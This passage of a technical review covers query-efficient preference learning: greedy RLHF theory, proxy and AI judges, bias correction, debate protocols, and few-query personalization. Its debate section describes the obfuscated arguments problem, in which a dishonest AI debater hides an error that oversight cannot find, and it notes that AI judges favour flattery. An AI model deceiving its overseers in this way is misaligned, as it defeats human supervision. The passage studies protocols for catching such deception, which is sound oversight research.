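*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that when training includes a KL penalty, a learner can be efficient without deliberately seeking out uncertain options. Bandit theorists had long assumed that such exploration was necessary. The greedy learner fits a reward model, computes the best KL-penalised policy for it, and samples both responses from that policy. Its regret after *T* rounds grows at most in proportion to log *T*, the same rate as for methods that add a bonus for uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, greedy sampling did about as well as those methods.

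The proof works because the KL penalty already causes exploration. The penalised policy multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential of its estimated reward. If rewards lie between −*B* and *B* and the penalty has strength β, no probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(2*B*/β). The policy can therefore still sample any response that the base model would write, even if early labels happened to be unfavourable.

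The strength of this guarantee depends on the penalty. The factor is about 7 when *B* = 1 and β = 1, but about 10⁴³ when *B* = 5 and β = 0.1. In the second case, the assumption would still hold even if a response almost never appeared.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) argues that greedy learning is faster than even logarithmic regret suggests. This kind of regret is zero only when the policy gives every response the right probability. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model gives them 3, 1 and 0. With equal base probabilities and β = 1, the best response should have a probability of 67%, but the policy gives it 84%. The regret is therefore positive, even though the reward model has identified the best response.

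Kang therefore counts only the reward lost by taking the reward model's top choice. By this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, and the expected regret of offline learning falls exponentially with the number of labels. A majority vote shows why. If 60% of people prefer one response, the majority picks the wrong one about 15% of the time with 25 labels, 2% with 100, and 0.002% with 400. Each fourfold increase in labels only halves the error in the estimate of that 60%.

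The result relies on a minimum gap between the best response and the rest, much like the bound of Ji and colleagues. It also requires that every reward function the model could learn has such a gap, and that training finds the best fit exactly. The only experiment has six possible responses and artificial rewards. Kang searched through 47 random problems to find one where the gap was always at least 0.2. The average gap in that problem was 1.9, large enough for raters to choose the best response over the runner-up 87% of the time. Greedy learning had almost stopped making mistakes well before round 100. The experiment illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence about tasks like essay writing, where the best two drafts may be almost tied.

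These proofs don't conflict with the label savings that SEA and the DeepMind method achieved. Saying that regret grows like log *T* leaves out the constant factor, and a method that needs a fifth of the labels may differ from greedy sampling only in that factor. Such a method would still cut a $50,000 labeling bill to $10,000. The proofs make it less likely that passive online sampling fails outright, which is consistent with its strong results in both sets of experiments.

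They also fit the results for XPO, whose bonus for uncertain responses brought little or no gain over passive sampling with the main rater. APL and ADPO, which select comparisons using the policy's implied rewards, also gained little from selection, at least with larger models. The two methods with clear gains use a separate reward model with many heads, so they can tell whether a comparison is uncertain because the responses are close in quality or because the model lacks data. Asghari and colleagues' online method without a reward model beat offline training but did much worse than their other online methods.

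## Can a cheaper judge stand in for an expensive one?

Choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the number of human labels needed severalfold. A developer can get even more from the same budget by using a few expensive judgments to train or check a cheaper judge, which then does most of the scoring. Ordinary RLHF already works this way. In the hypothetical run from the first section, the reward model scored about 26 responses for every human label.

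Which judge counts as expensive depends on the task. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats human preference labels as a middle tier, more informative than a machine's guesses but cheaper than exact answers.

### Training a proxy labeller

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, trained a small model to imitate a large AI judge. The expensive queries in their budget are therefore reward calls to one of OpenAI's GPT models, not human labels. The procedure has six steps:

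1. Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023, learns from about 3,000 example answers. This gives the initial policy.
2. The policy writes four responses to each of 16,800 new prompts.
3. A selection rule picks a small part of this material, and the GPT model scores it from 0 to 5 with written reasons.
4. A second copy of Llama-2 7B learns to produce the same evaluations. This is the proxy.
5. The proxy scores the responses that the GPT model never saw. The best and worst response to each prompt form a pair.
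6. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

With 1,700 queries, the proxy labelled about 15,000 pairs, nine times as many. (The paper describes the 1,700 as responses in one place and as prompts in another. If they are prompts with four scored responses each, the GPT model made 6,800 evaluations.)

Step 2 matters because the proxy has to judge the policy's own writing. Chen and colleagues also tried training the proxy on GPT scores for the original example answers. People had written most of those answers well, so most of the scores were high, and only 200 of the 3,000 scored examples could go into a balanced training set.

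For step 3, they compared random selection with k-center selection, which picks a varied set of items. It represents each item as a point in space and picks points so that every unpicked point is near a picked one. A simple approximation repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already picked. Unlike the methods that measure disagreement between reward heads, k-center selection needs no labels to start, so the developer can send all the queries in one round.

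The table shows the change in score from the initial policy, which had a 3.15% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 43.11% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The k-center columns are for the version that uses only the prompts.

| Queries | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, k-center | MMLU, random | MMLU, k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.61 | +0.70 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
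| 1,200 | +1.42 | +0.85 | +0.62 | +0.79 |
| 1,700 | +1.18 | +1.33 | +1.00 | +1.26 |
| 4,800 | +0.86 | +0.82 | +1.20 | +1.54 |

Scores typically varied by about half a point between random seeds, so the table is better evidence for the proxy than for k-center selection. More queries didn't always help, as the AlpacaEval gains shrank at 4,800 queries even though the proxy's accuracy kept rising.

Using the 1,700 evaluations directly improved the policy by less than 0.1 points. Without the proxy, DPO had far fewer pairs to learn from, so the proxy's advantage comes from turning a few judgments into a lot of training data. But on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the training prompts, scores fell as the share of proxy-labelled pairs grew.

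Llama-2 7B is now an old and weak model, but later work uses the same idea on a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human supervision with human-guided AI judges to assemble 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million were kept. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one on average over seven benchmarks. In *Active Reward Modeling* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton refine the selection step, arguing that a good set of comparisons needs both variety, as in k-center selection, and pairs with moderate differences in reward.

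### Scoring a response before anyone writes it

A cheap judge can also filter candidate responses in a deployed product. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the expensive judge's, and both are normally distributed. Picking the response the cheap judge scores highest out of 64 then gains an average of 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17 standard deviations of the expensive judge's score. Using the expensive judge to pick the best of 4 gains 1.03. A mediocre filter can therefore replace a few calls to the expensive judge if generating extra candidates costs little.

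Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, filter even earlier. Their method, HIA, is for models behind a paid API. A language model rewrites the user's prompt in 128 ways, and a *heuristic reward model* predicts how well the response to each version would score. Its only inputs are the prompt and the name of the model that will answer, so it is a value function evaluated before the first token. The *K* prompts with the highest predicted scores go to the paid model, and ordinary reward models score the *K* responses.

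In the experiments, the user wants a response with particular scores, such as a verbosity of 3 and a complexity of 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only an exact match counts as success. With *K* = 1 and a single target, the filter raised the success rate from 24% to 31% compared with sending a random rewrite, a difference of a little under two standard errors with 300 prompts. For targets based on political outlook, it raised the rate from 17% to 21% in the same best-of-n set-up but lowered it from 25% to 21% when combined with beam search, which revises prompts over several steps.

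The advantage faded as *K* grew, and random rewrites overtook the filtered ones as *K* approached 16. Inaccurate scores alone wouldn't explain this, because in the normal model above, filtering 64 candidates down to 16 before using the expensive judge still raises the gain from 1.77 to about 2.2 standard deviations. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that random rewrites are more varied, which leaves more to choose from in the final selection.

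HIA reduces the number of paid responses, and it doesn't count reward calls toward its budget because the reward models are small. The experiments don't show that it reduces total computation, since the same 70-billion-parameter model wrote both the rewrites and the responses. At the maximum lengths allowed, 128 rewrites take as many tokens as 64 responses. The method needs a much smaller model for the rewriting to reduce total computation.

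### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model that compares responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) found that it performed about as well as human feedback on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. RLAIF improved the policy even when the judge was the same model as the initial policy, which is plausible because judging answers is easier than writing them.

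The usual version still trains a reward model on the AI judge's choices. Lee and colleagues also tested a direct version, in which the AI judge scores every response during reinforcement learning, and it did better than the usual one. Its labels can't go out of date as the policy changes, but it calls the AI judge for every response in the training run, not just for the preference dataset. In the hypothetical RLHF example, that raises the number of calls from 20,000 to 512,000.

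Most people can judge these tasks, and equal average performance can hide systematic errors. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge as biased if its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. If 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, a judge that picks it 90% of the time is biased, even though it agrees with the majority. Known biases include favoring long answers and flattery.

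### Sending doubtful cases to people

An AI judge handles most comparisons well, so a developer could save the human labels for the rest. RLTHF, the method of Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, finds those cases without knowing the right answers:

1. An AI judge labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. For each one, the method computes the reward of the AI judge's choice minus that of the other response.
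3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so it stays.
4. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern, so the method reverses it without asking anyone.
5. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between, starting next to the reversed ones.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

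On one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries, Xu and colleagues report that combining AI labels with 6% to 7% of the human labels matched the quality of full human labelling. Policies trained on the combined labels did better than policies trained on human labels alone. For 100,000 pairs, at a dollar per human label, the human labels would cost $6,000 to $7,000 instead of $100,000, and the AI labels perhaps another $1,000.

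The method is good at finding isolated mistakes but could miss consistent ones. If the AI judge always favours longer answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, so the wrong labels receive large positive gaps and never reach a person. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in 100,000. The people checking it would notice if the judge had misunderstood the task, but perhaps not if it was wrong 5% of the time.

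*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses several AI judges. A cheap one sees each comparison first, and a stronger one takes over when the first isn't confident enough. The method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the comparisons it decides, and it often agrees with them more than the strongest judge does alone. It can do this because it may leave the hardest comparisons undecided. A developer who needs a label for every pair still has to get someone to label those.

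### Measuring bias with a random human sample

To detect consistent errors, people have to label some pairs chosen at random, including those where the AI judge seems reliable. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines such a sample with a large number of AI labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat Y_j - Y_j\big)$$

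where *p̂* is the win rate according to the AI judge, *m* is the number of pairs that people also labelled, and *Ŷ* and *Y* are the AI and human labels on those pairs, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The sum measures how much the AI judge overrates the model, and the formula subtracts this.

Suppose an AI judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new one 62% of the time. People compare the two models on 400 other prompts, drawn at random from the same source, and prefer the new one on 216, or 54%. The AI judge prefers it on 240 of the same 400, or 60%. The judge therefore overrates the new model by six points, and the corrected win rate is 62 − 6 = 56%. This is higher than the human 54% because the AI judge preferred the new model less often on the 400 prompts than on the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were slightly unfavourable to it.

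Its precision depends on how often the two kinds of label disagree. Suppose they disagree on 80 of the 400 pairs, with the AI judge favouring the new model on 52 and the old one on 28.

| Estimate | Win rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels | 54% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 10,000 AI labels | 62% | 0.5 points | none, but the estimate is biased |
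| Corrected | 56% | 2.3 points | about 480 |
| Corrected, with a weight of 0.58 | 55.2% | 2.0 points | about 610 |

The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which weights the AI labels by how useful they are. It starts from the human 54% and adds 0.58 × (62 − 60). The weight, 0.58, is calculated from the data and approaches zero when the AI labels don't help predict the human ones.

10,000 AI labels add the equivalent of about 210 human ones, and a million would add hardly any more, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 pairs. This limit applies even to an excellent judge, because individual raters are noisy. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, a judge that always picked the more popular response would still disagree with 27% of human labels. When the win rate is near 50%, the unweighted correction stops helping once disagreement reaches about 25%.

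The correction therefore helps mainly by preventing a wrong conclusion. A developer who trusted the 62% would report a small error margin around a number six points too high. In simulations with no real difference, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected AI scores produced false positives, while corrected tests kept them at the intended rate. Its software doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, because the correction can then be worse than ignoring the AI judge. Larger samples still leave a lot of uncertainty. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), with human-verified labels on 5% of the data, corrected rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking on one science benchmark, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.89.

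The labels that RLTHF collects can't serve as this sample because people label only doubtful pairs, where they would disagree with the AI judge much more often than on ordinary pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for a related case, in which earlier votes decide which two models people compare next.

### Correcting bias during training

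The same correction works on a training signal. At each step, the developer computes the policy's update from many AI labels, then adjusts it by the difference between human and AI labels on a small shared batch. The corrected update is unbiased but, as with the win rate, the few human labels limit its precision.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some bias in exchange for less noise. They multiply the human correction by a factor *a* between 0 (trust the AI judge) and 1 (correct it fully). With plenty of AI labels, the best value is

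$$a^\star = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here *B* is the size of the AI judge's bias in the update, *n* is the number of human labels in the batch, and *S* is the noise per human label that the AI labels don't account for. The expected squared error is then *a*\* × *S*/*n*, compared with *S*/*n* under full correction.

With *S* = 1 and 16 human labels, full correction has an error of 0.0625. If the AI judge's bias is 0.1, the best factor is 0.14 and the error falls to 0.0086, about a seventh of that. If the bias is 1, the best factor is 0.94 and the error is barely lower than with full correction. The best factor also moves toward 1 with more human labels, because the correction becomes more reliable.

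The method has to estimate *B* during training from the same scarce human labels. The analysis also assumes that every step uses new human labels, but a developer with only a few hundred has to reuse them, so their errors repeat instead of averaging out. In experiments on reward models, DPO and GRPO, with policies of up to 3 billion parameters, Frankel and colleagues still report better results than earlier methods that combine the two kinds of label.

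### Debate: when no person can judge the whole answer

All these corrections work only if people can give a correct label when asked. People can't do this for a long proof or a research project with hundreds of decisions. In a debate, two AI models argue about an answer to a problem like these, and a person judges the dispute. Ideally, the dispute narrows to one small point that the person can check.

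Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of the debate the judge has to read. In their main construction, a debater called Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation of *s* simple steps, this takes at most

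$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A computation of about a million steps takes 23, of which 20 only say where to look. The human judgment itself is a check of one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any problem that debate can settle efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's length.

The result relies on strong assumptions. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the error if there is one. The judge follows a fixed rule without mistakes, and the answer must break down into steps that are each clearly right or wrong. Real models have limited computing power, which leads to the *obfuscated arguments problem*, where a dishonest debater can build an argument with an error that neither debater can find.

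Several protocols are meant to deal with this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol that works for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers more problems, but guarantees correct results only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question by forbidding fragile arguments.

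In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says 66 do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice instead says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one could overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check them all. In that case, the protocol lets Bob win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

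If Bob picks a paper, Alice breaks down her claim about that paper in the same way, and so on to a depth *d*, where a person judges the remaining claim. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, so he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability. A complete check would cover 99³, or about 970,000, small claims.

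If every run ended with a human judgment, one question would still need 190 labels, which is a lot. In the doubly-efficient protocol, though, only the judge's queries need a person. A debater answers its own queries by predicting what a person would say, so a Bob that predicts people well could search on his own and show them only the flaw he found. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can search much faster if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. They assume these verdicts are fixed and correct, which noisy human labels are not.

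Experiments with people moderately support debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84% accuracy when two people debated and 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. When AI models of the time argued instead, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so debate brought no clear benefit.

Replacing the human judge in a debate with a cheap model may remove part of the benefit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a difference between human and weaker model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Fully automated debate can still work with strong models. *VeRA* (2026) used it to check 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. When GPT-5.2 judged alone, 55% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 92.5% with debate. But debate used up to 25 calls per answer instead of one,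 and the comparison doesn't show how well the single judge would do with 25 independent verdicts per answer.

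## What can be done with only tens or hundreds of queries?

Chen and colleagues' proxy judge needed about 1,700 evaluations to be useful, but one person who wants a dinner idea or a picture will answer perhaps ten or twenty questions. Twenty choices between two options carry at most 20 bits of information, far too few to train a reward model with hundreds of millions of parameters from scratch. But picking one of 20 prepared responses takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10. With so few queries, a method can choose among prepared options or adjust a small set of numbers, but it has to rely on existing models for everything else.

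### UserAlign: a few questions to one person

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, introduce a method called UserAlign that handles one request from one user:

1. GPT-4o writes 20 responses. Half are ordinary samples. For the other half, the model first lists different interests a user might have, then writes one response for each.
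2. A small, fixed text model turns each response into 64 numbers, called its features.
3. The user compares two of the responses and picks one.
4. UserAlign discards every possible taste that conflicts with the choice, then picks the next pair or stops.

A "taste" here is a list of weights θ, one for each feature. The reward of a response is the weighted sum θ·φ(*x*, *y*), where φ stands for the features, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns rewards into choices. A user who picks *y⁺* over *y⁻* must have a taste that satisfies

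$$\theta \cdot \big(\phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-)\big) \ge 0$$

This inequality divides the space of tastes along a flat boundary and rules out one side. Suppose there are only two features, spiciness and vegetable content, each ranging from −1 to 1. If the user picks a hot vegetable curry at (1, 1) over a mild risotto at (−1, 1), the weight on spiciness can't be negative. If the user also picks the curry over a hot chicken dish at (1, −1), the weight on vegetables can't be negative either, so the two answers together leave a quarter of the possible directions.

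UserAlign pairs the response that has the highest reward under the best-fitting taste with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under any taste not yet ruled out. When this margin falls to a threshold ε or below, UserAlign stops asking questions and gives the user the first response. With ε = 0.5, the best response in the pool would beat the chosen one at most 62% of the time, provided that the user's true taste has not been ruled out.

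The theory behind the method allows for noisy answers, so it discards a candidate taste only when it fits the answers much worse than the best-fitting one. With 64 features, the allowed gap in total loss is more than 660. A model that gives every choice a 50% chance has a loss of only 0.69 per comparison, so even the hypothesis that the user has no preferences would survive the first 900 comparisons. In the dinner task, this noise-tolerant version hadn't met the ε = 0.5 threshold at the cap of 199 comparisons. UserAlign instead treats every answer as exact and meets the threshold after 11.4 comparisons on average.

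### Does the preference model earn its keep?

Each simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, given a short description of a person to imitate. Pădurean and colleagues measured how often the simulated user preferred the chosen response to GPT-4o's default answer. Their main baseline queries the user on random pairs and then fits the weights. UserAlign did much better, but random pairs are a weak baseline.

A better one is a knockout, in which the user compares each winner with a new candidate. It needs no features or model of the user's taste, and if the user answers consistently, it finds the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons. With ε = 0, UserAlign took between 19.1 and 21.1 comparisons on the three text tasks with 64 features. For a pool of 40 images, it took 49.3, while a knockout takes 39.

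The model should help more when the pool is too large to work through, so Pădurean and colleagues also tried 1,000 dinner suggestions. The last column below is calculated from the best-of-n formula rather than measured. After *t* comparisons, a knockout has found the best of *t* + 1 random candidates, which beats a random response (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2) of the time. A random candidate beat the default answer in 52% of cases, so the two were about equally good.

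| Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign | Knockout (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 82.7% | 96.7% | 95.5% |

UserAlign's standard errors are between 1.5 and 2.8 points, so the last two columns are indistinguishable. On the original pool of 20 dinners, UserAlign reached 100% after 11.4 comparisons, against about 93% for the calculation. The paper doesn't test a knockout, so it is unclear how much of UserAlign's success comes from its model of taste and how much from always challenging the current favourite.

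The study by Pădurean and colleagues is more encouraging than most in this field because it used human participants. They recruited 960 crowdworkers, who each spent about 7.5 minutes and earned $1.80. Some played an assigned character and others followed their own taste.

| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, assigned character | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Dinner, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
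| Game-hero image and similar, assigned character | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Game-hero image and similar, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Each figure comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of three to four points. The smallest gain, for images and people's own taste, could easily be due to chance, and that setting is the closest to a real product.

UserAlign treats answers as exact, so a single mistake permanently discards the user's true taste. If a user picks the less-liked response 5% of the time, the chance of 20 answers without a mistake is only 36%. If later answers leave no taste that fits, UserAlign uses the best-fitting one and stops asking. Most mistakes happen between responses of nearly equal reward, where they do little harm, and the method still worked on a two-feature task with users who chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Pădurean and colleagues also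 note that people usually know what they want during a short session. UserAlign keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a user who answered ten questions about dinner on Monday has to answer them again on Tuesday.

### What users have to share

UserAlign can learn from so few answers because it assumes that each person's taste is a different weighting of the same features. If none of the features measures humour, the system can't learn that a user likes jokes, however many comparisons the user makes. Two other methods rely on other kinds of shared structure.

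*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) presents ED-PBRL, a method that learns a person's taste in pictures and shares the questions as well as the features across users. It prepares all the questions before the user answers any. Each question shows four images, and each image's features are 768 numbers that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, computes from the image's prompt.

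It does this with the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers would pin down the weights. The exact value depends on how likely the user is to pick each image, and nobody knows this in advance. ED-PBRL assumes that each of the four has a one-in-four chance. The information from one question is then

$$I = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{q=1}^{4} \phi_q\phi_q^\top - \mu\mu^\top$$

where φ_q is the feature vector of image *q* and μ is the average of the four. This is just the covariance of the features on display. If the images differ only in colour, the answer teaches nothing about composition. If they lie twice as far apart on some feature, one answer is worth four for learning the weight on that feature. The algorithm looks for ways of writing prompts that make the total information large for the style differences that matter, which takes about ten minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary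 of 5,000 phrases.

In the main simulation, GPT-4.1-mini played users with ten different tastes, such as "noir" or "watercolor". After 300 choices, the learned weights predicted 60.4% of new choices, compared with 51.1% when the questions were random and 25% for guessing. Across the ten tastes, the advantage over random questions averaged 9.4 points, with a standard error of about 5. The protocol splits each method's own questions into training and test sets, so the two methods were tested on different questions, and choices between images selected to be far apart may be easier to predict.

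A second experiment avoids this problem by testing both methods on prompts made from phrases that neither had used. ED-PBRL recovered the simulated user's weights more accurately in this test, but that user's taste was exactly the weighted sum that the method assumes. The evidence from people consists of sample images for one participant who liked forests.

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents MPG-DPO, which replaces hundreds of features with five readable ones. A small AI judge scores every queried response for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. A response's scores are the same for every user, but users differ in which trade-offs they accept.

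Suppose a user picks a response that is 2 points more correct and 1 point less concise than the other, and later picks the more concise of two equally correct responses. On the correctness and conciseness dimensions, these choices give the directions (2, −1) and (0, 1). MPG-DPO assumes that the user would also prefer a response that differs from the other by any sum of positive multiples of these directions. The set of all such sums is the *preference cone*. If a new pair differs by (4, −1), there is no need to ask the user, because that difference is twice the first direction plus the second and so lies inside the cone. A difference of (1, −1) lies outside the cone, as does its reverse, so that comparison is worth a query.

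| Method | Shared by all users | Learned from one user |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | features of the responses | weights for a single request |
| ED-PBRL | features of the prompts, and the questions | weights for all pictures |
| MPG-DPO | five quality scores | acceptable trade-offs |

Five dimensions should in principle need few labels, but the MPG-DPO experiments don't test that. They start from comparisons collected beforehand and fine-tune 7-billion-parameter models over three passes through a large set of prompts, with one query per update pair. On AlpacaEval 2, the best of the three models reached a length-corrected win rate of 60.7%, against 59.0% for online DPO with the same number of queries. AI judges stood in for users, and in the main experiments the judge that played the user also wrote the scoring rules for the five dimensions. A real user might care about something those dimensions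 don't cover.

### Flow-Direct: letting every score guide every later image

Learning what one person likes is a different problem from producing images, molecules or car bodies that score well when each score takes money or time. With only a few hundred reward calls available, it would be wasteful to discard each score after one update, as policy-gradient training does.

Flow-Direct, the method of Tan and colleagues, keeps every score. It works with flow models, which start from random noise at time *t* = 0 and move it in small steps until it is a finished image at *t* = 1. The model's parameters stay fixed. At each step, Flow-Direct adds a push to the unfinished image *z*:

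$$\Delta(z) = \frac{1}{1-t}\sum_i \big(w_i^{+} - w_i\big)\,x_i$$

The *x_i* are images that the reward has already scored. The weight *w_i* is high if *z* could plausibly be an early stage of *x_i*, and it is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - t\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-t)^2}\right)$$

The reward weight *w_i⁺* is the plain weight multiplied by e^(*r_i*), where *r_i* is the image's score, and rescaled so that the reward weights add up to one. If *z* is equally close to two scored images and one scores 2 points higher, the plain weights are both 0.5, while the reward weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The differences are +0.38 and −0.38, so the push is toward the higher-scoring image and away from the other.

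The method generates the first 16 images without guidance and uses their scores to compute a push for the next 16. It computes a new push after each round and applies the sum of all earlier pushes to the next. Because the weights in a push always sum to zero, it can only point along differences between images that the reward has already scored. Tan and colleagues consider this a strength, since it keeps new images close to what the model naturally produces. But if none of the early images differs in the right way, the guidance can't push new images in the direction needed.

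In the experiment with paid Gemini ratings, each method could use 800 calls while trying to generate images that matched one complicated prompt. Flow-Direct's last batch averaged 9.0 out of 10. Tan and colleagues also report how many times fewer calls Flow-Direct needed to match each rival's final result, and dividing 800 by those factors gives a rough learning curve for Flow-Direct.

| Rival method | Its final rating after 800 calls | Calls Flow-Direct needed to match it |
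|---|---|---|
| Evolvable | 2.0 | 16 |
| TreeG | 5.0 | about 61 |
| FK-Steering | 6.9 | about 196 |
| DSearch | 7.5 | about 288 |

So Flow-Direct was at about 7 after 200 calls, and the next two points took another 600. The 50-fold efficiency gain over Evolvable reported in the top row can be misleading. Because the first 16 images are unguided, it shows only that Evolvable ended up no better than the base model without guidance. The same is true of the 100-fold gains in the tasks with 1,600 calls.

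Best-of-n is a stronger baseline. In ten tests, Tan and colleagues generated 1,600 independent images from the base model and kept the best one. With the same number of reward calls, Flow-Direct's *average* final image scored higher than that best image in nine of the ten tests. Its guidance therefore leads to images that the base model would almost never produce.

The stored scores also help with new prompts, at least closely related ones. Tan and colleagues collected scores for pictures of dogs from a model that predicts how attractive people find an image. Reusing those scores raised the average for new dog pictures from 5.68 to 6.44, and for cat pictures from 5.54 to 6.13, even though no cat pictures had been scored for the stored set. Adding the pushes from two rewards gives images that balance both. The method amortises the queries without any training, although computing the push takes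 time and memory in proportion to the number of stored images.

### Surrogate rewards and searches over noise

The other way to reuse scores is to fit a surrogate, a small network that predicts the expensive reward. The surrogate takes almost no compute to call. Unlike a real laboratory test, it also has a gradient, which can show how to change an image to raise its score.

A surrogate trained on a few hundred scores will be wrong about many images, so it matters which images are scored next. SEIKO, which Uehara and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the surrogate's prediction. Suppose the surrogate predicts 7.0 for one kind of image, give or take 0.2, and 6.5 for another, give or take 1.0. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the totals are 7.2 and 7.5, so the next real calls go to the second kind. SEIKO also penalises images that the original model would be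 very unlikely to generate, because the bonus alone would favour nonsense images that no one has scored.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents SQDF, which can fine-tune an image model using the gradient of either a reward network or a surrogate. The main difficulty is judging unfinished images, a problem that value functions address in text. Instead of training a value function, SQDF uses a second model, called a consistency model, to predict the finished image directly from the noisy one. It then uses the reward of that prediction as an estimate of the soft value. Early in the process, the noise could still become many different images, which a single prediction represents poorly, so SQDF gives early steps less weight. With a hypothetical discount of 0.9 per step and 50 steps, the first step would count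 for 0.6% as much as the last.

SQDF also uses a KL penalty, and it saves reward calls by keeping earlier images in a buffer and training on them again. Kang and colleagues found that when the reward was a network with a known gradient, SQDF raised scores while losing less variety and prompt accuracy than two methods that follow the gradient without a KL penalty. They also report high sample efficiency when the reward is a black box with a limited query budget.

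Trust-region noise search, a 2026 method, optimises one sample at a time. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished image, so the method can search for better noise without changing the model. A trust-region search looks in a neighbourhood around the best point so far, usually widening it after a success and narrowing it after repeated failures. The method needs no surrogate or reward gradient, but the results for one image's noise are of little use for the next image. At 100 calls per image, 800 calls are enough for eight images.

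That makes noise search a natural choice for a single poster or car body. A developer who needs thousands of images for related prompts would do better with Flow-Direct's stored scores or a fine-tuned model. The main Flow-Direct comparison includes neither surrogate-based fine-tuning nor noise search, so how the approaches rank at equal budgets is an open question.

### What a few hundred queries can't establish

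A good result from 200 calls may not show how well a method works in general. The Gemini experiment used one prompt and three random seeds, so its error bars reflect random noise but not variation across prompts. In ED-PBRL, the results depended heavily on the style being tested. Its designed questions were 28 points better than random ones for the cyberpunk style and 23 points worse for the forest style. A developer with only enough queries to test one of these styles would have reached a confident conclusion, but which conclusion would have depended on the style.

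Rare failures are even further out of reach. If *n* randomly chosen outputs contain no failure, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

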